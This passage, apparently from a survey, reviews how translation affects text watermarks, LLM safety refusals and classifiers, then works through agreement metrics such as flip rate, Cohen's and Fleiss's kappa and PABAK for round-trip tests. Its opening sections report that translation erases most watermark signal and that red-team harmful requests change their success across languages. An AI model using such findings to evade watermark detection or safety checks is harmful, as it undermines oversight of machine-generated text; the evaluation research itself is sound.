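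| Watermark | Correlation, Baichuan-7B | Relative error, Baichuan-7B | Correlation, Llama-2-7B | Relative error, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.05 | 93.0% | 0.10 | 90.0% |
| Unbiased | 0.14 | 97.6% | 0.19 | 97.2% |
| SIR | 0.28 | 90.4% | 0.21 | 83.8% |

Every watermarking method lost most of its signal in translation, though SIR did best on both measures, as its design would suggest. Watermarks survived no better in French and German, which are closer to English, than in Chinese and Japanese. For KGW on Baichuan-7B, the correlation was 0.03 for French and 0.07 for Chinese.

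Neither the correlation nor the relative error shows how many watermarks a detector would still find. Suppose three texts have watermark strengths of 4, 6 and 8, and the detector flags any text at 4 or above. If translation halves the strengths to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the detector finds only one of the three. If the strengths instead become 8, 6 and 4, the correlation is −1, but the detector still finds all three. The average relative error is 50% in both cases. The results of He and colleagues are so poor on both measures that the damage is in little doubt, but milder results would be hard to interpret without detection rates.

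Evaluating a detector also requires unwatermarked texts, to show how often it raises a false alarm. *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets its detection thresholds from the scores of such texts. It tests four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, using 500 examples and translation models from the OPUS-MT collection. One of them, X-SIR, extends SIR by treating words with the same meaning in different languages as one unit, so that a green word should have a green translation. X-SIR showed promise across languages, but all four methods were vulnerable to some form of translation.

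The choice of test languages may have made such methods look better than they are. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) note that earlier tests of multilingual watermarks covered only high-resource languages. They found that the watermarks failed after translation into medium- and low-resource languages. They attribute this to the grouping of words by meaning, which requires whole words in the model's vocabulary. For many languages, the vocabulary contains mostly word fragments, which have no clear translation to be grouped with. Their own detection method, STEAM, uses back-translation to search for the watermark among 133 candidate languages.

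A watermark can show that a particular model produced a text, which is narrower than showing whether any machine did. It also doesn't settle whether a machine translation of human writing should be labelled machine-generated. If a student wrote an essay in Kazakh and translated it with a watermarked model, the English version would carry the watermark even though a person wrote the original.

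## Why do some languages lose more, and do translated tests predict results on native text?

No single property of a language explains why classifiers lose more on it. Poor translation, scarce training text, words split into many tokens, distance from English and unfamiliar cultural references tend to occur together, so a low score in Yoruba or Javanese fits all five explanations. The studies that come closest to separating these factors mostly test language models that answer questions or refuse requests, so their results apply only partly to classifiers. A translated test can also rank models differently from a test written in the language itself.

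### Translation errors

If poor translation causes the losses, models should fail more often on badly translated texts than on well-translated ones in the same language. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English exam questions that DeepL had translated into other EU languages. Eight models answered 651 translated questions and their English originals, and four other language models marked errors in the translations. The researchers estimated the effect of a translation error while controlling for language, exam, model, faults in the English question and whether the model had answered that question correctly.

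A marked translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions the models had solved in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. One French translation rendered the moral judgment "wrong" as *faux* ("false"), which turned the question into one of fact. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases, with an average loss of 6.8 points, so errors lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points overall.

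The marks were unreliable, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. GPT-5.2's marks matched those of professional linguists with an F1 of only 0.55, and the other three language models did much worse. The result also concerns differences within a language, so translation errors can explain why one language loses more than another only if they are more common or more harmful there.

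### An equation that separates model, prompt and language

Average failure rates can't show whether a language is difficult, certain models are weak in it, or a few texts went wrong. Item response theory, a method from exam research, estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models' responses to harmful requests. They measured how often a model responds safely, usually by refusing, and did not study classifiers.

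Their prompts came from MultiJail, a collection of 315 requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from five companies and varied the settings that control how random a model's output is, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300, two people agreed with its judgments 93% and 97% of the time.

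For prompt i, model configuration j and language L, the equation is:

P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [ (θ(j) + δ(j, L)) − (β(i) + γ(L) + τ(i, L)) ] )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(j) | How safely the model behaves in general |
| δ(j, L) | How much more or less safely this model behaves in language L than in English |
| β(i) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ(L) | Extra difficulty that all prompts share in language L |
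| τ(i, L) | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in language L |
| α(i) | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A safe response becomes more likely as the model's ability (in the first pair of inner brackets) exceeds the difficulty (in the second). If the two are equal, the probability is 50%.

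Suppose α is 1, a model has an ability θ of 2.0 and a prompt has a difficulty β of 0.5. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Swahili adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt, the probability falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. If the Swahili version of this prompt also has a gap τ of 2.0, the probability falls to σ(−0.8), or 31%.

Each quantity corresponds to a different pattern in the data. An unsafe model fails on many prompts in every language, while many models fail on a difficult prompt even in English. If otherwise safe models all fail on one prompt in one language, τ in the equation accounts for the failure.

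These patterns do not give a unique solution on their own. Raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set γ, δ and τ to zero in English. They also kept τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts, chosen because their results had varied least between languages. For the remaining prompts, they assumed most gaps were small unless the data clearly indicated otherwise.

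Anchors should have no genuine gap, but in simulations based on the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors had one, compared with 50% of all prompts. Anchors also can't separate γ from δ. If every model behaves less safely in Javanese, the equation fits equally well whether Javanese is a harder language or all the models are worse at it.

### What the safety study found

Each language's average safety rate predicted whether held-out responses would be safe barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The full equation reached 0.94, and 0.89 without τ, so most of the variation came from the model and the prompt.

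Zhang and colleagues found that low-resource languages had more prompts that were harder than in English, even after allowing for each language's overall effect. Outside the anchor set, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Automatic translation quality scores had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so the scores explained only about 1% of its variance. Native speakers also rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had an even weaker correlation with τ (−0.01).

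Severe mistranslations nevertheless produced some of the largest gaps. Of the 50 largest gaps among the rated translations, six were for translations that the native speakers had judged poor or unintelligible, compared with about two expected by chance. In one Bengali prompt, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and in another, "drugs" became "medicine". The first prompt no longer contains a harmful request, so the analysis can count a reasonable answer to it as a safety failure.

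A rank correlation like this one gives little weight to a few extreme cases, so the figure of 1% of the variance is compatible with severe outliers. It also does little to explain why languages differ from one another, because the researchers calculated the correlation within each language. If all the Javanese translations were equally poor, the effect would appear in γ or δ and leave τ unchanged. Also, only 11% of the rated translations had notable problems, and the automatic scores correlated weakly with the native speakers' ratings (0.09 to 0.29).

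A loss can be worth measuring even if it explains little of the variance. For example, if models answer 60% of questions correctly, the 6.8-point effect that Thellmann and colleagues found explains only about 0.4% of the variance in whether individual answers are right.

Surprisingly, 22 of the study's 61 configurations failed most often in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 are not independent cases, but counting each model once gives a similar share (six of 16).

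A model might seem safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok responses for this, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts. The language with the most failures depends on the model family and is not necessarily one with little training text.

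### What would carry over to a classifier

The method would transfer better than the numerical results. A tester could replace the models with detectors, the prompts with labelled texts and the safe responses with correct verdicts. For a round-trip test, L would be the pivot language. A large τ would then indicate a text that many good detectors misjudge after one particular translation, and annotators could relabel such texts first.

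This would take many detectors, because with only three, one detector's error could easily be mistaken for a property of the text. The tester would also have to analyse positive and negative texts separately. MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful requests, so its results show the equivalent of missed positives but not false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it.

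Neither the 1% figure nor the 22 configurations should be expected to recur with detectors. A refusal depends both on whether the model recognises harm and on how a company has trained it to behave, while a detector only has to recognise harm.

### Training data

Lent's topic classifiers are better evidence for the role of training data because they were tested on the same sentences from the same translator. mBERT did much worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while XLM-R large did about equally well in both. The African-language losses in *UbuntuGuard* are harder to attribute, since the translator and the guard models may both have been trained on little text in those languages.

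The type of training text matters as well as the amount. Artetxe and colleagues trained a model on English sentence pairs and tested it on pairs machine-translated into English from other languages. Accuracy was 82.2% for pairs from French and 66.8% for pairs from Urdu. When they translated the training pairs into Finnish and back, accuracy rose to 86.0% and 73.6%. The gap between the two languages shrank from 15.4 points to 12.4, so about a fifth of it was due to training on native English and testing on translated English.

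### Script and word splitting

Language models split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.1 tokens per word in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 3.0 in Yoruba. They tested whether four models represent sentiment consistently in each language, using 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics. In each pair, one writer is pleased and the other annoyed.

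A model represents each message internally as a list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average for the annoyed messages from the average for the pleased ones to get a "direction" for sentiment. They did this separately for two groups of topics and compared the two directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

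Agreement was lowest where the models split words most. But three languages are too few to establish a cause, and they also differ in grammar and in how much training text the models had. A classifier could still do better than guessing when the directions were inconsistent. With one model, agreement in Yoruba was 0.10, but a classifier using the same representations correctly identified the sentiment of 62.5% of the messages, compared with 50% for guessing.

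Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a prompt's gap and how many more tokens it had than the English version (correlation 0.01). As with translation quality, extra tokens could still help explain differences between languages, because γ and δ absorb any effect shared by a whole language.

The *HaloGuard* results are evidence against script alone as an explanation, but the language of a text does affect how models represent it. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared representations of sentences in 18 languages, taken from language models without further training. In 36.2% of comparisons, an unrelated sentence in the same language was closer to the original than its own translation was. A detector built on such representations may need a different threshold for each language. This matters less in a round-trip test, because the text returns to its first language.

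### Distance from the source language

Translation between similar languages is often easier, so losses might grow with distance from English. Chen and Avgustinova, in *Are Language-Agnostic Sentence Representations Actually Language-Agnostic?*, found some support for this when they used sentence representations to search for matching sentences across languages. Their results correlated with language similarity but also depended strongly on the route by which the test sentences had been translated.

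The safety study offers little support for explaining the differences by distance from English or scarcity of digital text. The average absolute value of τ was 0.54 in Chinese and 0.55 in Italian, although Italian is much closer to English. It was larger in Korean (0.78) than in Swahili (0.60), although Swahili has far less digital text.

Differences between texts can matter as much as differences between languages. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, found that translation difficulty explained only part of the translationese in English and German texts, and that the complexity of the original sentences was among the best predictors. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, the average similarity between English tweets and their Polish translations ranged from 0.84 for tweets about Hurricane Sandy to 0.92 for tweets about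 Black Lives Matter. If a tester used the Sandy tweets for one language and the Black Lives Matter tweets for another, the effect of topic could be mistaken for an effect of language.

### Cultural content

An accurate translation can still refer to things unfamiliar to readers of the new language. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and very large gaps. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a request in Bengali for an American Social Security number. In five of the 12, the request also seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone. The same check on prompts with small gaps would be needed to tell whether 12 of 30 is unusually many.

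Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tested language and cultural content separately. Their benchmark has 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. For the 670 that mention particular places, people or institutions, they compared four versions:

| | American references | Korean references |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Adapted |
| Korean | Translated | Translated and adapted |

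For example, fluent Korean speakers changed an American military test site to a South Korean one. The researchers scored 14 models' responses for harmful content on a scale from 0 to 100.

Translation into Korean lowered the harm score by an average of ten points on the 565 requests without local references. On the other requests, Korean references lowered the score by about four points. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was seven to eight points smaller when the references were also Korean. Testing these models on translated American content would therefore have exaggerated how much more cautiously they treat Korean requests about Korea.

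Prompt wording had a large influence. Red-teamers, who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, had refined the original prompts against mostly American models, and translation may have removed some of what made them effective. When Lee and colleagues reduced each prompt to a plain request and measured how often models complied, the average effect of language was only 0.9 percentage points. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often.

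The models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. A lower harm score therefore partly reflected general caution, much as a detector can catch more harmful texts by flagging more texts overall.

Like the item response study, *ROK-FORTRESS* measures how language models respond to requests, but one lesson probably applies to detectors too. If developers choose test texts because they are difficult for English detectors, the translations may be easier for reasons unrelated to the new language. Adapting the references in the texts instead of translating them would make a test more realistic, but annotators would have to check the labels again.

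### Translated tests as substitutes for native text

In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues gave clear early evidence that translated tests can overstate improvement on native text. Training a multilingual model on English that had been translated into Spanish and back raised its accuracy on professionally translated Spanish from 85.5% to 87.1%. On examples written by native Spanish speakers, accuracy rose only from 81.0% to 81.4%, and a version trained on English translated into Finnish and back scored 80.8%.

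The researchers traced the gain to the loss of shared words when the two sentences of an example are translated separately. A model trained on round-trip text relies less on words that the sentences share. In an English test where shared words were misleading, one model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6% after round-trip training. On a test of opposites, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6%, so the training had not improved its understanding in general.

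Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure how much traces of English raise scores on translated Chinese tests. They call this the translation tax and define it through:

score on the translated test − score on a natural Chinese version = translation tax + effect of changed meaning

Nobody has the natural Chinese version of the same questions, so Lin and colleagues used three indirect estimates, which disagreed.

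One measure used a round trip, in which three models answered English questions before and after the questions were translated into Chinese and back. Average accuracy fell by 2.2 points (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without one model that often returned no readable answer, the fall was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. This measure includes errors by the translator, and the researchers had dropped the round-trip questions that differed most from the originals.

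A language model also rated how visible the traces of English were in 26 questions. The ratings did not predict which questions had worse results after round-trip translation, but results changed for only one of the 26.

The remaining estimate compared accuracy on MMMLU, a general-knowledge test translated from English, with accuracy on INCLUDE, which contains questions from regional Chinese exams.

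| Model | Translated Chinese test | Native Chinese test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 |
| gpt-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 |
| deepseek-chat | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 |
| qwen-max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 |
| glm-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 |

Qwen-max ranks fourth on the translated test and first on the native one. Only qwen-max and deepseek-chat have score differences between the two tests that are larger than chance would easily produce. Both are Chinese models and may be better at the subjects Chinese regional exams cover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

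Lin and colleagues therefore compared two wordings of the same questions. A language model rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese, and average accuracy across five models rose by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions classed as having many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those with few. If these results are right, translation made the questions with many traces harder, whereas the translation tax is supposed to make questions easier.

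The way the researchers selected questions could have produced this contrast, which they treat as evidence that some questions are more sensitive to translation. They classed a question as having many traces if three models solved it in English but at least one failed in Chinese, and as having few traces if all three solved it in both languages. Any rewording would tend to help the first group, where there were errors to correct, and hurt the second, where those models could only get worse.

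Thellmann and colleagues are more optimistic about rankings. They estimated how their eight models would have scored without translation errors and found almost the same order. But their calculation assumes that an error affects every model about equally, so it could hardly have changed the order. It also corrects only for translation errors, and an exam translated without errors still has American content.

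The choice of translator can reverse a comparison between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models a political questionnaire in its official Spanish and French versions and in DeepL translations from English. Within each language, answers to the two versions mostly correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. Yet for Qwen-2.5, the difference between the Spanish and French economic scores changed from −0.31 to +1.06. A small difference between languages may therefore not be real, even when answers to two translations agree closely.

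Round-trip texts that start as native writing keep more of its character than translations from English do. Said and colleagues also calculated sentiment directions for translated and round-trip texts in Hausa and Yoruba and compared them with the native directions. The median similarity was 0.34 for human translations from English, 0.40 for machine translations from English and 0.76 for native texts translated into English and back. Much of this difference arises because the round-trip texts are versions of the same native messages, while the translations started from different messages written in English. A tester can therefore use round trips to see how translation changes native Hausa, but needs native texts to start with, because translating English does not produce them.

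## What does agreement between a classifier's verdicts show about its F1 loss?

Agreement between a classifier's verdicts before and after round-trip translation only loosely limits how much F1 it can have lost. One detector can keep 97.5% of its verdicts and lose 11 points of F1, while another changes more than twice as many verdicts and loses no F1. Agreement scores are attractive because testers can compute them for texts that nobody has labelled.

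### Flip rate and agreement rate

The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict differs between two versions, and the agreement rate is the share whose verdict stays the same:

agreement rate = 1 − flip rate

In the running example, a detector reads 1,000 texts, 100 of them positive. After round-trip translation, its true positives fall from 80 to 60 and its false positives from 20 to 15. If verdicts change only from positive to negative, 25 of them change and the agreement rate is 97.5%.

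A second detector starts with the same counts. It stops flagging 15 true positives and 15 false positives, and starts flagging 15 positives it had missed and 15 harmless texts it had passed. Sixty verdicts flip, but all four counts in its confusion matrix stay the same. A third detector never flags anything.

| | Flips in one direction | Flips in both directions | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 75 | 70 | 0 |
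| Flagged only before the round trip | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Flagged only after the round trip | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Flagged in neither version | 900 | 870 | 1,000 |
| Agreement rate | 97.5% | 94.0% | 100% |
| F1 before | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 after | 0.686 | 0.80 | 0 |

Ranking the three detectors by agreement rate is misleading. It puts the useless one first, and the one that lost 11.4 points of F1 ahead of the one that lost none.

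Even for a single detector, the number of flips is a poor guide to F1. If all 25 flips had been true positives that the detector now missed, F1 would have fallen to 0.63. If the detector had instead caught the 20 positives it used to miss and dropped five false alarms, F1 would have risen to 0.93. The agreement rate is 97.5% in both cases.

Agreement is more closely related to accuracy than to F1. As with Lent's topic classifiers, accuracy cannot change by more than the share of verdicts that flip, provided that the correct labels stay the same. In the first case, 20 flips introduced an error and five corrected one, which gives the loss of 1.5 points.

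The number of errors also limits the number of flips, because a verdict that is correct both before and after the round trip cannot have flipped. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice tests with reordered options, noting that accuracy limits the flip rate even though the rate is calculated without the correct answers. The second detector makes 40 errors before the round trip and 40 after it, so at most 80 verdicts could have flipped. A high agreement rate is therefore almost automatic for a very accurate detector, but it is no evidence of accuracy.

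### Cohen's kappa

Two sets of verdicts will often match by chance, especially if nearly all of them are negative. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own share of flagged texts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

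The first detector flags 10% of the texts before the round trip and 7.5% after it. By chance, both verdicts would be positive for 0.10 × 0.075 = 0.75% of the texts and negative for 0.90 × 0.925 = 83.25%, so p_e is 0.84. Kappa is then (0.975 − 0.84) / 0.16 = 0.84. The second detector flags 10% both times, which gives a p_e of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.67. The third has a p_e of 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

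*Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses the term "kappa deflation" for the gap between the agreement rate and kappa. The gap is 0.13 for the first detector and 0.27 for the second. But kappa still ranks the two detectors in the wrong order by F1 loss, because it measures whether verdicts match, not whether they are right. A common scale describes any kappa above 0.80 as "almost perfect" agreement, and the first detector scores above that even after losing a quarter of its true positives.

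Kappa does show some failures that the agreement rate doesn't. A detector that flags 25 of 1,000 texts before translation and none after it has an agreement rate of 97.5%, the same as the first detector, but its kappa is 0.

A 2026 result shows exactly how kappa depends on flips. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. They rearranged Cohen's formula for two-way verdicts into:

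κ = 1 − flip rate / (1 − p_e)

For the first detector, kappa is 1 − 0.025 / 0.16 = 0.84. Kappa follows from the flip rate and the share of texts flagged in each version, so it contains no further information about the verdicts. It rescales the flip rate so that a flip counts for more when chance agreement is high.

Kappa depends on the share of texts a detector flags, which makes it hard to compare between collections. If a detector flags the same share before and after the round trip and 2.5% of its verdicts flip, kappa is 0.95 when that share is 50%, 0.86 when it is 10% and 0.36 when it is 2%. A lower kappa for Hausa than for French may therefore only mean that the detector flags a smaller share of the Hausa collection.

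### Rare classes and adjusted scores

When one class is rare, kappa can be low even if raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no". Kappa rose to 0.77, although there were still seven disagreements.

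Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high. In an example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters judge 100 cases. They both answer "yes" in 90 cases and disagree in ten, five in each direction. Agreement is 90%, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05. Kappas for more than two raters have the same problem, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains.

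One response is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

PABAK = 2 × agreement rate − 1

PABAK is Cohen's formula with chance agreement fixed at 50%. It gives 0.77 for both versions of the dog data and 0.80 for the example with the negative kappa. It is only the agreement rate on another scale, so it has the same limitations. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, which compared ways of surveying streets from photographs, recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa because PABAK does not account for how common each category is.

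Positive agreement is more useful for a detector, because it leaves out the texts that neither version gets flagged for. If a is the number of texts flagged in both versions, and b and c are the numbers flagged in only one, then:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Positive agreement has the same formula as F1, with the verdicts on the original texts in place of the correct labels. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting it with negative agreement, the equivalent for the other class. In the dog data, the examiners' agreement was 94% for "yes" but only 22% for "no".

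| Detector | Agreement rate | Kappa | PABAK | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 25 of 100 flags | 97.5% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Loses 30 of 100 flags and gains 30 others | 94.0% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Loses all of its 25 flags | 97.5% | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Never flags | 100% | undefined | 1.00 | undefined |

PABAK is the same for the detector that lost a quarter of its flags and the one that lost all of them, and it is perfect for the one that never flags. Positive agreement separates the first three, but it ranks the detector with the stable F1 below the one whose F1 fell. No score computed only from the two sets of verdicts can correct that, because the verdicts alone don't show which of them were right.

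A classifier whose flags halved after translation could also have twice the kappa of one whose flags rose slightly, even with the same number of flips. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters say "yes" 60 and 70 times, and 0.26 when they say it 60 and 30 times.

Maximum kappa, the highest kappa possible given how many texts the detector flags in each version, helps with this problem. The first detector went from 100 flags to 75, which takes at least 25 flips, so its maximum is 0.84. Its actual kappa is also 0.84, so it made no more flips than the drop in flags required. The second detector kept 100 flags, so its maximum is 1, but its actual kappa is 0.67 because it stopped flagging many texts and flagged the same number of others instead.

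### More than two languages

Testers often use several pivot languages, or translate a text into several languages and compare all the verdicts. They can then average the agreement over pairs of verdicts or require all the verdicts to match.

Average pairwise agreement is the share of language pairs with matching verdicts, averaged over the texts. If n is the number of languages and n_j is the number of them in which a text received verdict j, the agreement for that text is:

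Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Unanimous agreement is the share of texts that receive the same verdict in every language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) calls these two scores soft and hard consistency.

If a detector flags a text in nine languages out of ten, its verdicts have a pairwise agreement of (9 × 8) / (10 × 9) = 80%, but the text counts as a complete failure under a measure that requires unanimity. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of repeated verdicts by language models, uses a third measure, defining the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, which would be 10% for this text. Readers therefore have to check how a paper defines "flip rate", since the figure for this text could be 10%, 20% or 100%.

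The pairwise average can stay high even when one language often disagrees with the rest. If nine languages always agreed and Thai differed from them on 30% of the texts, only the nine of 45 pairs that include Thai would be affected, and the average would be 94%. Unanimous agreement would be 70%, but that score wouldn't identify Thai as the cause. Unanimous agreement can't rise when a tester adds a language, so scores from tests with five and 50 languages aren't comparable.

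Fleiss's kappa applies a chance correction to the pairwise average:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = Σ p_j²

P_o is the average pairwise agreement and p_j is the share of all verdicts, over every text and language, that fall in class j. Because Fleiss's kappa pools the languages to estimate chance agreement, it counts differences in how often the classifier flags texts in each language as disagreement. For Shankar and Bangdiwala's raters, who gave 60 and 30 "yes" answers, it would give 0.19 instead of Cohen's 0.26. Like the pairwise average, it is a single figure and cannot show which language is responsible for the disagreement.

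### Chance baselines

Papers usually report unanimous agreement without correcting for chance, so the reader needs a baseline. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) asked language models the same multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic and French and measured how often all three answers matched. With four options and random guessing, the second and third answers each have a 1/4 chance of matching the first, so the baseline is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6%.

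That baseline applies to a model that chooses every option equally often. The Llama model in the study gave three matching answers 17.6% of the time before the researchers trained it on Arabic versions of the questions, nearly three times the baseline. But a model that ignored the questions and chose one option 55% of the time and each of the other three 15% of the time would give three matching answers just as often: 0.55³ + 3 × 0.15³ = 17.6%. After training on half of the Arabic questions, the rate was 52.6%. To reach that rate by favouring one option, a model would have to choose it about 80% of the time.

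A detector's verdicts are usually even less balanced. If a detector flagged a random half of the texts in each of three languages, its three verdicts would all agree on 25% of the texts. If it flagged a random tenth, they would all agree on 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. Without the share of texts flagged, a figure of 75% could therefore describe either a fairly consistent detector or one that was almost guessing.

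Resck and colleagues tested three language models on questions about everyday life in eight languages. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised pairwise and unanimous agreement, partly because the models began to choose one option repeatedly. Fleiss's kappa discounts such repetition because favouring one option also raises the agreement expected by chance.

### Outputs that contain no verdict

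A classifier built on a language model sometimes refuses, replies in the wrong format or gives an answer that is not among the classes. Dropping these outputs can make the classifier look more consistent than it is. If a model labels a text toxic in six languages and gives unreadable replies in two, dropping those two leaves six verdicts that all agree.

Resck and colleagues address this with the Singleton Fleiss's kappa, which gives each invalid output its own category. An invalid output therefore matches no other output, even another invalid one. For the text above, 15 of the 28 language pairs match, so agreement is 54%. The extra categories barely affect chance agreement because each contains only one output. As the number of texts grows, the score approaches an ordinary Fleiss's kappa that keeps invalid outputs in the total and counts them as disagreements.

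They also set the score to 0 when every output is the same, where the ordinary formula is undefined. The detector that never flags would then score 0. This is a convention, though, and a perfect detector tested only on harmless texts would score 0 too. Treating all invalid outputs as different can also be too strict, because a guard that refuses to judge the same violent text in every language is consistent, even though its refusals are unhelpful.

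How a study counts unreadable replies can change the measured flip rate more than the rewording does. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and counted how many verdicts changed. For Gemini-3-Flash, the flip rate above the model's normal variation was 7.6% when they used only readable replies and 26.6% when they counted every unreadable reply to a reworded policy as a flip. They report both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the reply format.

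### Agreement on verdicts and on correctness

Some researchers measure whether a model is correct on the same items across languages, rather than whether it gives the same output. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave models competition problems in up to 55 languages, marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and computed Fleiss's kappa on those marks. They describe observed agreement as the share of problems on which all languages agree, but their formula averages agreement over pairs of languages. If the mark for one of 55 languages differs from the rest on a problem, 96% of the pairs still agree, but the problem would count as no agreement under the description in the text.

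With more than two classes, the two kinds of agreement can differ. If a topic classifier labels a sports story "travel" in one language and "health" in another, its outputs disagree, but they agree in correctness because both are wrong.

With two classes, matching verdicts are always both right or both wrong, so the agreement rate is the same whether it is calculated on the verdicts or on their correctness. Kappa differs between the two because the share of correct verdicts differs from the share of flagged texts. In the running example, the first detector has a kappa of 0.84 on its verdicts and 0.72 on their correctness, while the second has 0.67 and 0.22. The second detector's errors before and after the round trip overlap in only ten texts out of 40, which is not apparent from its kappa on verdicts.

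Labels also make it possible to split the agreement rate into useful and harmful parts. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, splits agreement across repeated runs into the share of cases given the right verdict every time and the share given the same wrong verdict every time.

| Detector | Agreement rate | Right in both versions | Wrong in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
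| Flips in one direction | 97.5% | 94.0% | 3.5% |
| Flips in both directions | 94.0% | 93.0% | 1.0% |
| Never flags | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The last row shows why the third detector's agreement is perfect. The detector labels every text harmless both before and after round-trip translation, so both times it is right about all 900 harmless texts and wrong about all 100 positive ones.

Equal accuracy in two languages does not guarantee agreement. Resck and colleagues point out that a model could be right 60% of the time in each language but fail on entirely different questions. It would then be right in both languages on only 20% of all questions.

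### Flips that occur when nothing changes

A trained classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same text the same score every time. A language model used as a classifier may change its verdict between identical runs, and these changes are its baseline jitter. If a tester runs such a model once on the originals and once on the round-trip versions, some of the verdicts that change would have changed without translation.

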